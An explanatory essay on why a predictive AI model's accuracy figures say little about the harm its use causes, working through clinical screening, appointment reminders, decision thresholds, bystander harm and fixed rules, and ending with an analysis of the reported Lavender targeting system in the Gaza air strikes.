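# Why a model's accuracy says little about harm when the action taken on it is crude

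## What an accuracy figure measures and what happens after the prediction

A predictive AI model takes in data about a case and estimates something its users do not yet know, such as whether a tumour is malignant, whether a thief made a payment, or whether a phone belongs to a combatant. Most models return a score, often a probability. The organisation using the model picks a threshold and flags every case that scores above it. Someone then acts on the flag, as when a surgeon operates or a bank freezes an account.

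Developers and vendors usually sum up a model's quality by stating how often its outputs are correct, which they measure on the model alone. The EU's AI Act will require providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for some of these systems and on 2 August 2028 for the rest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

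### The basic measures

Suppose a clinic uses a model to screen 1,000 people for a condition that 20 of them have, a base rate of 2%. The model flags 67 people, and later tests show who was ill.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Accuracy in the strict sense is the share of all cases the model got right, here 18 plus 931 out of 1,000, or 94.9%. Recall (doctors say sensitivity) is the share of ill people the model flagged, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision (doctors say positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who are ill, here 18 of 67, or 27%. So the vendor can truthfully advertise a model that is right 95% of the time, even though nearly three in four of the people it flags are healthy.

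With 980 healthy people and only 20 ill ones, a 5% error rate among the healthy produces 49 false alarms, more than twice the number of ill people. In a clinic where 200 of 1,000 visitors have the condition, the same model with the same error rates flags 180 ill people and 40 healthy ones. Its accuracy barely changes (94.0%), but its precision jumps to 82%.

Worse, a program that flags nobody would score 98% in the first clinic, higher than the real model. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 review, warns of this problem in screening for rare conditions, and Google advises developers to avoid accuracy when one class far outnumbers the other.

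Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. If the clinic lowers it, the model catches more ill people but also raises more false alarms. Where to set it is more a medical question than a statistical one, as the example of ADNEX shows. This model estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates it on data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX put 578 women in the high-risk group, 414 of them correctly, and missed 20 cancers. Accuracy was 79% and recall was 95%.

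The 164 false alarms are accepted because a threshold of 10% amounts to a judgement that up to nine needless advanced operations are acceptable for each one that a patient needs. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range anywhere from 5% to 40%. The choice of threshold therefore already reflects a view of how bad the action is when it is wrong. If a flag led to a second scan instead of advanced surgery, the sensible threshold would be different, even with the same model.

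Two further measures, AUC and calibration, describe a model's scores before anyone sets a threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the scores match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 people with a score of 30% turn out to have the condition. ADNEX ranked well, with an AUC of 0.91, but it underestimated risk overall, as 23% more women had malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

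A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91 because the order of the patients would not change, but every woman would fall below the 10% threshold and nobody would get advanced surgery. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the model's probabilities for these patients, calibration improved but accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse, because more women with benign tumours were now above it. They conclude that good ranking and good calibration are not enough to justify using a model to guide decisions, and that an evaluator also has to weigh the harm from false positives against the harm from false negatives.

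### From the prediction to the outcome

Weighing the errors assumes that a flag leads to the intended action, and often it does not. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the gap between predictive scores and evidence of better results. Its examples include bail decisions and a hospital sepsis alarm that had a high reported AUC but missed most sepsis patients in an outside test. The paper assigns a letter to each step between the data and the result. This scheme fits an everyday case well. *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce missed MRI appointments at the University Hospital of Zurich.

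| Symbol | What it stands for | The MRI appointments |
|---|---|---|
| X | Data about the case | Age, distance from the hospital, earlier missed appointments |
| R | The model's score | Estimated probability that the patient will not come |
| Ŷ | The label made from the score | "High risk" if the score is above the threshold |
| D | The decision, chosen from the available actions | A reminder call three to five working days ahead, or no call |
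| Y | The outcome | The patient comes, or fails to come with less than two days' notice |
| Z | The policy that settles who gets a score and which actions exist | One coordinator, calls on Mondays and Thursdays, about ten a week |

The policy Z affects the model's apparent behaviour more than one might expect. The researchers chose the threshold for "high risk" to produce about ten calls a week and leave enough patients for a comparison group, so who counted as "high risk" depended on how much time staff had.

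The calls ran for nine months in 2023. On calling days, the researchers randomly assigned high-risk patients to get a call or no call. They added high-risk patients from other days to the no-call group. In the call group, 21.9% of 274 patients missed their appointment, compared with 22.0% of 460 patients in the no-call group.

The model was part of the problem. Its AUC was 0.65 on past appointments and 0.61 on new ones, partly because the mix of appointments had changed since the training data was collected. But 116 of the 274 patients never answered the phone, and the coordinator did not routinely try again. A far better model would have given the coordinator a better list of patients to call, but it would not have solved the problem of unanswered calls. Patients who answered missed 18.4% of their appointments, compared with 26.7% for those who did not. This is weak evidence that the calls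 helped, since people who answer their phone may be more dependable.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* by splitting D into the treatment a clinician intends and the treatment the patient receives. In their account, the same model with the same threshold can produce different outcomes, depending on whether clinicians follow the recommendation and whether anyone then carries it out. The average compliance rate isn't enough to determine those outcomes, because doctors who overrule a model mostly on high-risk patients can have the same rate as doctors who overrule it mostly on low-risk patients, with very different results.

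Reminder calls have worked elsewhere. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) cites a review of three trials in which calls to patients picked by a model cut the risk of a missed appointment by a median of 39%. No study has compared targeted reminders with reminders for everybody, so how much the prediction added is unclear. The published accuracy figures do little to answer that question. They range from 52% to 99.44% across 52 studies of missed appointments, and Flagel does not believe the highest ones.

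The same prediction error can do more harm if the clinic acts on it differently. Suppose one clinic responds to the label "high risk" with a reminder call, and another books a second patient into the same slot. When the model is wrong, the call takes a minute of the patient's time, but the double booking brings two people to one appointment, and somebody waits or goes home. Both clinics could use the same software, with the same scores and the same accuracy. One American health system in Flagel's survey tried outreach with its vendor's model but refused to use the model for overbooking, on grounds of equity. That decision was about how to use the predictions, so no test of the model would show it.

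### Testing the model and testing the chain

A component evaluation tests the model alone against labelled data. In the notation above, it compares R or Ŷ with Y and leaves out D and Z. An end-to-end evaluation follows the whole chain, from the input to the effect on people, and compares the result with a stated alternative. The Zurich trial did this on a small scale by comparing flagged patients who were due a call with flagged patients who were not.

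A model's value depends partly on what it replaces, which is seldom either perfect judgement or nothing at all. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without the model. In a bail hearing, that is the judge's own discretion. In a housing office, it may be a list of priority categories that mixes need with local ties and older ideas about who deserves help. High accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to improve on these practices.

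Results from schools and universities are mixed. Liu and colleagues report that an advising programme built on student data raised graduation rates at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for identifying likely dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect. The two studies are only loosely comparable because they differ in method and in the age of the students, but nobody could have predicted either result from the models' error rates.

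The distinction also applies to models that don't score people. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, point out that good test results for the object recognition a car uses to park do not make the car safe, because it must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, gives the example of a router, which sends each request down a cheap or an expensive path. The router can be right on average and still send the most serious cases down the cheap path. Yet testing still focuses on the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system.

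Component tests are still useful. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) treats them as complementary to tests of real workflows: benchmarks help developers understand and fix a model's failures, and workflow tests inform the decision to deploy it. Sometimes a good prediction is nearly all a decision needs. In an example from Raji and colleagues, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a good forecast, because everyone knows that an umbrella keeps off the rain. A good prediction is not enough when nobody knows what the action does, or for whom. The patients most likely to miss a scan may be the ones a phone call helps least, but a model that ranks patients by risk will still put them at the top of the list.

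Measuring a model's accuracy again once it is in use can be a badly misleading way to check for harm. If a model predicts poor survival for a group of patients, doctors withhold treatment because of the prediction, and the patients die, the model's record looks excellent. Withholding treatment (D) changed survival (Y), so the deaths it caused count as correct predictions. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, and they found that models with good ranking or good calibration after deployment can still make patients worse off.

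*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate AI systems that distinguishes failures from harms. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice. A safeguard can stop a wrong output before it reaches anyone, and people can be harmed without any technical failure. The amount of harm depends on how many actions follow and how much damage each one does, and people decide much of that after the model produces its score.

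Harm can arise at four points after the prediction. The action may be coarse, meaning that it harms bystanders, is all-or-nothing, or is hard to reverse. Cases may be batched, so that someone approves or acts on many together without examining each one. A policy override, which is a rule or order, may replace the model's output or change what follows from it. Finally, human review protects nobody if the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to stop a wrong decision.

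## How the same accuracy can produce very different amounts of harm

Of those four points, the coarse action is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose an organisation acts against N people whom a model has flagged. The model's precision is p, so N(1 − p) of the flags are wrong. Each action also harms k bystanders on average, whether or not the flag was right. For a phone call k is zero. It is high for air strikes on homes, such as those in Gaza that relied on Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants. The number of people harmed unintentionally is

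N(1 − p) + Nk

If a model with 90% precision flags 1,000 people and the action taken on each flag harms four bystanders, 100 wrongly flagged people and 4,000 bystanders are harmed. Model error accounts for only 100 of those 4,100 people, or 2.4%. A perfect model would spare only those 100, while reducing the number of bystanders harmed per action from four to one would spare 3,000 with the same model.

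| Precision | No bystanders | One bystander per action | Four bystanders per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 90% | 100 | 1,100 | 4,100 |
| 99% | 10 | 1,010 | 4,010 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

A model that is wrong half the time, but whose flags lead to an action that harms no bystanders, causes half as much unintended harm as a perfect model whose flags lead to an action that harms one bystander each time. A wrong flag adds at most one unintended victim per action, while k, the number of bystanders harmed per action, has no upper limit.

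The two parts of the formula are equal when k = 1 − p, which is one bystander for every ten actions at 90% precision and one for every hundred at 99%. The more precise the model is, the fewer bystanders per action it takes to make up most of the harm.

This crude count treats a bystander and a wrongly flagged person as equally harmed, and it leaves out both the cases the model missed and the good that correct actions do. It also holds N fixed, although an organisation may well act more often once it trusts its model. If precision rises from 90% to 99% and the organisation doubles its actions to 2,000, wrong flags fall from 100 to 20, but the number of people harmed unintentionally rises from 4,100 to 8,020.

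### When a prediction justifies acting

Bringing in the good that an action does requires weights. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true positive, C the harm of acting on a false one, and h the harm to each bystander, all on one scale and all compared with doing nothing. If the probability that a flag is right is q, acting brings an expected benefit of qB and an expected harm of (1 − q)C, plus kh for the bystanders in either case. Acting is worthwhile only if

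qB > (1 − q)C + kh

which rearranges to

q > (C + kh) / (B + C)

If B = 10, C = 5 and h = 1, the threshold with no bystanders is 5/15, or 0.33. With four bystanders it rises to 9/15, or 0.6, so a probability of 0.5 no longer justifies acting. With ten it is 15/15, or 1, and since no probability can exceed 1, no prediction can justify acting. The threshold reaches 1 whenever kh equals B, whatever the value of C. Beyond that point a better model doesn't help, and the organisation needs to take a different action or not act at all.

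Without bystanders, the formula reduces to C/(B + C), a treatment threshold that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in 1975. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added the option of ordering a test and derived two thresholds to separate the doctor's three options (withhold treatment, order a test, or treat). Testing is valuable because it lets the doctor respond to an uncertain case without giving full treatment. An organisation that can only take full action or none has to choose one of them even when a case is uncertain.

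B, C and h are value judgements, like the one behind the 10% threshold for ADNEX, and no dataset contains them. The bystanders seldom get to choose h. In the example with four bystanders, setting h at 2 instead of 1 gives a threshold of 0.87, and setting it at 0.5 gives 0.47. Two officials who chose these values could agree on every fact about a case with a probability of 0.7 and still disagree about whether to act.

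In medicine, the person who bears the harm often has a say in the decision. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) includes the patient's own values in the formula. Suppose an untreated disease leads to a serious complication in 20% of patients, a drug halves that risk, and the drug itself seriously harms 2% of those who take it. If the patient minds both harms equally, treatment makes sense once the probability of disease exceeds 0.02/(0.5 × 0.2), or 20%. For a patient who minds the drug's harm twice as much, the threshold is 40%. The threshold also rises from 20% to 40% if the drug is half as effective as doctors thought. The decision therefore also depends on how well the action works, which a test of the model's accuracy doesn't measure.

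Published thresholds don't always come with this reasoning. For patients who have had a blood clot, many guidelines classify a five-year recurrence risk above 30% as high and a risk of 3% or less as low. Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell how anyone had arrived at those figures.

The weights also allow a fairer comparison between improving the model and narrowing the action. With 1,000 flags, 90% precision and four bystanders, the total value of acting is 900 × 10 − 100 × 5 − 4,000 × 1, or 4,500. A perfect model would raise it to 6,000, and cutting the bystanders to one would raise it to 7,500. Counted in people spared, the narrower action did thirty times as much as the perfect model. Counted in value it does only twice as much, because the perfect model also turns 100 mistakes into 100 successes. Anyone who set h at 0.5 would find the two improvements equally good. (Net benefit,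 a measure that a later section explains, uses similar weights to compare models.)

### Better information and fixed rules

A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s supports a version of the natural intuition that a more accurate model can at worst be useless. The theorem compares two sources of information about an unknown fact, such as two medical tests for the same disease. One source is a "garbling" of the other if someone could reproduce its results by adding random noise to the other's, without knowing the truth.

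*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out Blackwell's result that three conditions on two sources of information are equivalent: the second source is a garbling of the first, meaning the first with noise added; every strategy possible with the second is also possible with the first; and every decision-maker who updates beliefs by the rules of probability and then picks the best action does at least as well with the first, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they stand to lose. They do at least as well because someone with the first source can always add the noise and behave as they would have with the second.

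The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines one signal as more informative than another only if it is more useful for all decision problems. Many pairs of models can't be ranked this way because each is better for some decisions. A more accurate model isn't necessarily more informative either. The program that flagged nobody in the screening clinic was more accurate than the real model but provided no information.

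The theorem also doesn't establish whether better information helps at all. With ten bystanders per action in the example above, the decision-maker can do no better than never acting, even with a perfect model.

More importantly, the guarantee assumes that the decision-maker can choose the best action for each probability, and often they can't. A regulator may have to apply a test it specified in advance, or the law may dictate how to respond to the results of a safety inspection. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) shows that better information can then make things worse.

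The earlier numbers show how. With four bystanders per action the right threshold is 0.6. Suppose that the organisation's policy fixes it at 0.5, perhaps because somebody set it when the action was less destructive. The model scores 1,000 people, of whom 400 are true positives. Four models, each more informative than the one before, give these results:

| Model | Probabilities it assigns | Accuracy at the 0.5 threshold | People acted on | Value under the fixed rule | Value with free choice |
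|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% for everyone | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 25% for 500 people, 55% for 500 | 65% | 500 | −375 | 0 |
| C | 10% for 500 people, 70% for 500 | 80% | 500 | +750 | +750 |
| D | 0% for 600 people, 100% for 400 | 100% | 400 | +2,400 | +2,400 |

Model B is more accurate than model A, and all its probabilities are correct. But under the fixed rule, the organisation acts on 500 people at a probability of 55%, which is too low to justify harming four bystanders each time, so the upgrade does net harm. A decision-maker with the same scores who was not bound by the rule would act on no one. Model C is accurate enough that the rule no longer does net harm. As accuracy improves, the results therefore get worse before they get better, while a test of the model alone would show steady progress.

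Iqbal and Rainforth show that better information is certain never to increase the expected loss if, and only if, the expected loss from following the rule is a concave function of the probability. This means that splitting a group into a higher-risk and a lower-risk half never raises the average loss. The 0.5 rule fails this condition because the loss at 40% is zero, but the average of the losses at 25% and 55% is 0.375 per person. A fixed threshold of 0.6 would have met it, because a decision-maker free to choose would use the same threshold. The danger comes from a rule that doesn't fit the losses from the action, and a rule that once fitted them may stop fitting when the action changes.

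In one simulation, a manufacturer inspects goods for a customer who accepts a lot only when at least 80% sure it is good. Each inspection destroys some of the goods. When the researchers designed the inspections as though the manufacturer would make the final decision, the inspections stopped as soon as the manufacturer had enough evidence to decide. The customer accepted fewer than 1% of the lots, and the plan did worse than random inspection. Designing the inspections around the customer's actual rule cut the loss by more than half.

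A rule can also be based on the wrong quantity. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to reduce overtreatment among patients with end-stage cancer. It gives palliative radiotherapy only to those with the longest predicted survival, using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner, so the model is right about them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would help and gives it to the ones it wouldn't. A more accurate forecast of survival would not fix this, because the right decision depends on how much each patient would gain from treatment.

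### Rankings that change with the decision

Reversals can happen even when the user chooses freely and well. A standard accuracy score averages over all of a model's errors, but only some of them affect a given decision. A fruit grower worried about frost, for example, loses nothing if the forecast is 15 °C and the actual temperature is 12 °C.

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared the conventional physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with Arches, a machine-learning model. The two did about equally well on a standard score for temperature forecasts over Europe in 2021, particularly 15 days ahead. The researchers then simulated growers deciding whether to pay for frost protection. Relying on Arches at 15 days lowered costs by up to 15% for hardy crops, which only severe cold kills, but raised costs by up to 11%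 for crops that mild frost damages.

The two models differed little in a third task, in which a wind farm had to decide how much electricity to promise. Raeth and Ludwig suspect this is because the decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds and penalises errors about equally across that range, much as a general accuracy score does. If they are right, reversals should be most common where a decision depends on a narrow band of outcomes. Raeth and Ludwig made up the cost figures, so the percentages do not describe any real farm. But their simulated growers always took the cheapest option given the forecast, so poor decisions by users cannot explain the results.

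A second study from the same year, *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025), used demand forecasts to decide how much tuna a distribution centre should order each month. It ranked the forecasts by a standard accuracy score and by their financial results, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Agreement was −0.22 on one part of the test data and 0.51 on the other. When the researchers trained a small neural network to reweight the accuracy score to match its financial consequences, agreement rose to 0.70 and 0.79. The study modelled a simplified business that carried no stock from month to month, but the improvement suggests that a simple test of predictions can stand in for evaluating the full decision, provided that somebody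 first measures what the errors cost.

*ActTime* (2026) scores models at three levels: predicting what will happen, predicting what an action will change, and choosing an action. Across four domains, the order of the models reversed in 17.8% of comparisons between the first and second levels, and in 28.4% between the second and third. The order usually held at each step, but less often at the last one, which is closest to the outcome.

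*RehearsalBench* (2026) found something similar when language models had to forecast the effects of changes at simulated banks and then propose a plan. Two models, Luna and Haiku, improved on a simple baseline forecast by similar amounts, 59% and 62%. Haiku's plans, like those of six other models, were worth roughly 5–7% of what the bank would have spent without any change. Luna's were worth 0.7%, mainly because some cost more than making no change. However, the best forecaster also had the highest score for its plans.

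*From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions* (Kim, 2026) gives reason not to make too much of these reversals, though it does report one clear case, in which forecasts decided where to issue a fixed number of traffic alerts. The most accurate forecaster was also the best one to use when there was no penalty for changing the alerts. With a substantial penalty for each change, a smoother and less accurate forecaster did better in all 100 runs, because the accurate one followed every short-term fluctuation and kept switching the alerts.

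Kim then looked for the same pattern in 362 other comparisons on real data. In 155 of them, the most accurate forecaster appeared not to be the best one to use, but none of the 155 passed all of Kim's checks. In 96, the two forecasters already differed without switching costs, so those costs alone could not be the cause. The rest were near-ties, were statistically uncertain, or did not recur often enough. A change in which forecaster ranks first is weak evidence by itself, but failing a check does not show that accuracy was a safe guide, and the 96 may well be real mismatches with another cause.

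Sometimes the only problem is the choice of accuracy measure. A grid battery operator earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive, so the order of the prices matters more than their exact level. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026) found that the usual measures of forecast error were a poor guide to such decisions and that rank correlation, which measures whether a forecast gets the order right, was a better one. Once a forecast's rank correlation passed a certain level, retraining the forecasting model specifically for the decision was expected to bring little further benefit.

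### When accuracy is most of what matters

That last result favours people who put their effort into prediction, and they also have a strong general argument. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue that researchers had concentrated on whether policies cause their effects and had neglected a large class of decisions that mainly need a good forecast. The umbrella example comes from their paper, which compares it with a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought. The policymaker needs to know whether the dance causes rain, but someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is.

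Write X₀ for the action, Y for the outcome (here, rain) and π for the payoff. The effect of the action on the payoff has two parts:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first part is the action's direct value. This depends on the outcome Y, since an umbrella is worth a lot in the rain and nothing in the sun, so the policymaker needs a prediction of Y. The second part is how much the action changes Y, multiplied by how much Y matters, and estimating it requires knowledge of cause and effect. An umbrella has no influence on the weather, so the second part is zero and an accurate forecast is enough. A rain dance does not keep anyone dry, so the first part is zero. The dance's value depends entirely on whether it brings rain, and the policymaker could not learn that from even a perfect weather forecast.

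The harm formula leads to the same conclusion for actions like the umbrella. If the action harms no bystanders, only N(1 − p) remains, and raising precision from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the unintended harm. If a mistake is also easy to undo, C is small, and what matters is mostly whether the model finds the right cases. When an action is precise, reversible and already known to work, it makes sense to spend any extra money on improving the model.

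Kleinberg and colleagues apply the idea to hip and knee replacements. Doctors understand the benefits of the operation well, but recovery is painful and takes months, so it makes little sense for a patient who will soon die. Among 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010 under Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, 1.4% died within a month and another 4.2% died later in the first year. A model using 3,305 facts from earlier insurance claims could identify a group for whom the operation was a much worse choice, even though the average death rates made it look worthwhile for nearly everybody.

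The researchers simulated reallocating operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to eligible patients at lower risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million to people who would live to benefit. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had the most to gain, which would have undermined the plan, and found no sign of this in records of earlier visits and treatments for joint pain.

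The paper acknowledges that the plan would postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would not have died, or nearly four for every futile operation avoided. Whether that is acceptable depends on the weight C, which here reflects how long those patients would wait and how much pain they would be in. A better model would directly reduce their number, because the action affects only the patients the model sorts. Mistakes in some of the other decisions the paper lists, such as whom to detain before trial, are harder to undo.

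Even where prediction is the main problem, the money spent on improving accuracy could be used in other ways. Raji and colleagues cite recent work in which expanding access to a service improved people's welfare more than better predictions of who should receive it. For joint replacement, that would mean paying for more operations. More of the low-risk patients would get one and nobody would wait longer, though the futile operations would continue.

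## Actions that reach beyond the person identified: air strikes in Gaza

Unlike an operation on the wrong patient, which harms only that patient, a bomb dropped on a house harms whoever is inside, even when the model has picked the right man. The best-documented case is Lavender, a machine-learning system that the Israeli army reportedly used to choose people to kill in Gaza after 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240.

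Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. The army denies much of what they told him. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the army's systems. Unless another source supports them, the details of the process come only from the officers' accounts.

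In earlier wars, before the Israeli army bombed someone at home, an officer had to establish that the target was a senior commander, find his address and confirm that he was there. The army did this for a few dozen people. After 7 October, it decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. People made that decision without a model, and it raised the number of targets from dozens to tens of thousands, far more than analysts could research one by one.

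### From a score to a bombed house

Lavender gave nearly every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) describes the method as positive-unlabelled learning: the developers supply data about a few confirmed militants, and the system scores everybody else by how closely they resemble those militants. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a similar machine in a 2021 book and gave examples of suspicious traits, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Officers chose the score above which a person became a target. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people.

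About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved the system for general use. Officers no longer had to ask why it had picked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. To confirm a junior target's identity, they only had to check that he was a man, since neither group has women in its military wing. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target.

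That check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of this second kind.

The army then had to find the people on the list. Its surveillance could link almost everyone in Gaza to a family home, so waiting for a man to come home was easier than catching him at a military site. A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm the technical details. It also warned that tracking a phone is an unreliable way to track a person in a war, because people often change numbers or devices. One officer told Abraham that when the pace of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative.

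Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save the more expensive guided ones. An unguided bomb usually brought down the whole house. If a junior target lived in a high-rise, the army left him alone, because hitting a single floor would have taken a costlier weapon.

The army also fixed in advance how many civilians a strike on a junior target could kill. One officer put the limit at 20 and another at 15. Previously, the army had allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, supports the higher figure and traces it to an order that took effect at 1 p.m. on 7 October. The army also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could put at risk each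 day, according to Dawn. For comparison, an American general who helped run the campaign against the Islamic State said his limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission to risk 15 civilians.

Software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house with ten residents was counted as having five. To save time, nobody watched the house to check. Such an estimate can be right on average but badly wrong for a particular house, especially one that displaced relatives have moved into. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

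The estimate was probably also too low for the houses the army struck. "Where's Daddy?" selected houses whose owners still came home, and a man's family is more likely to still be there than his neighbours' families if he comes home at night.

Finally, the target could leave between the alert and the strike. One officer described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family before the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside. The army had also stopped carrying out its usual post-strike assessments for junior targets, so it often did not know how many people it had killed or whether the target was among them.

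### What the 90% covered

The 90% figure measures precision, because the staff sampled people whom Lavender had already selected. It does not show how many militants the system missed. The check tested little of the process, although the sample was large enough for its purpose. With 300 names, for instance, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way.

| What had to be true | How the army settled it | Did the sample test it? |
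|---|---|---|
| The man belonged to Hamas | Lavender's score and a threshold | Yes, on whatever definition the checkers used |
| He was a lawful target | A decision to target all ranks of the military wing | No |
| The phone was still his | Automatic matching of phones to people | At best on the day of the check |
| He was at home when the bomb fell | An alert from "Where's Daddy?", sometimes hours old | No |
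| The number of civilians inside was within the limit | An estimate from the number of residents before the war | No |
| The bomb would hit only him | It wasn't expected to | No |

Even the first row is uncertain. Abraham describes the sample in one place as a test of affiliation with Hamas, and in another as evidence about membership of its military wing. These are very different because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A person who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If the checkers used the term equally loosely, they could have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

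Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes an imaginary model that looks for men of fighting age who are connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. Even if the model found exactly those people, an analyst would learn very little about whether the army may lawfully attack them. Under the laws of war, an army may attack members of an organised armed group and people taking a direct part in the fighting, and it must presume that everyone else is a civilian. An attack on a genuine fighter is also unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Checking a sample of names can't show whether the harm would be excessive, because that depends on who else is in the house and the fighter's military importance.

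### Why the check lapsed when the threshold moved

B. told Abraham that his superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that on days when the officers ran out, they lowered the threshold for attacking. The definition of a Hamas operative also widened at times, and Lavender then picked out police officers and civil defence staff.

Suppose that 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 90% of them are militants. The army then lowers the threshold, adding another 10,000 people who resemble known militants less closely, and only half of them are militants. The whole list now has a precision of 70%. But if the army has already bombed the first group, all its remaining targets come from the second, where precision is 50%. An officer who still relied on the original sample would expect 10% of these targets to be misidentified, when the actual figure is 50%.

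These numbers are invented, and nobody has published Lavender's precision at any lower threshold. But if higher scores mean a higher chance of being a militant, lowering the threshold almost certainly reduces precision. The staff could have measured the change by checking a fresh sample of the newly added names. A sample from the whole list would have included people the army had already attacked.

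If the definition is widened and the checkers adopt it too, precision may stay at 90% or even rise while the share of actual fighters on the list falls.

### One operative and ten civilians

An officer whom Abraham calls A. said that in a typical calculation for a strike on a home, the house held one Hamas operative and ten civilians. He pointed out that most of the people killed would be women and children.

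Suppose the army carries out 100 such strikes, every target is at home, and each bomb kills everyone inside, for a total of 1,100 deaths. If the model's precision is 90%, 90 of the dead, or 8.2%, are militants the army meant to kill. With a perfect model, 100 would be, or 9.1%. In general, the share of the dead who are intended militants is p/(1 + k), where p is the model's precision and k is the number of civilians in each house besides the target.

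| Other people in the house | 50% precision | 90% precision | 100% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 15% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 4.3% | 4.8% |

The real share would be lower still if some targets had left. If one in five had, the same 100 strikes at 90% precision would kill 1,080 people, of whom 72, or 6.7%, would be militants. No figures exist for how often targets had left.

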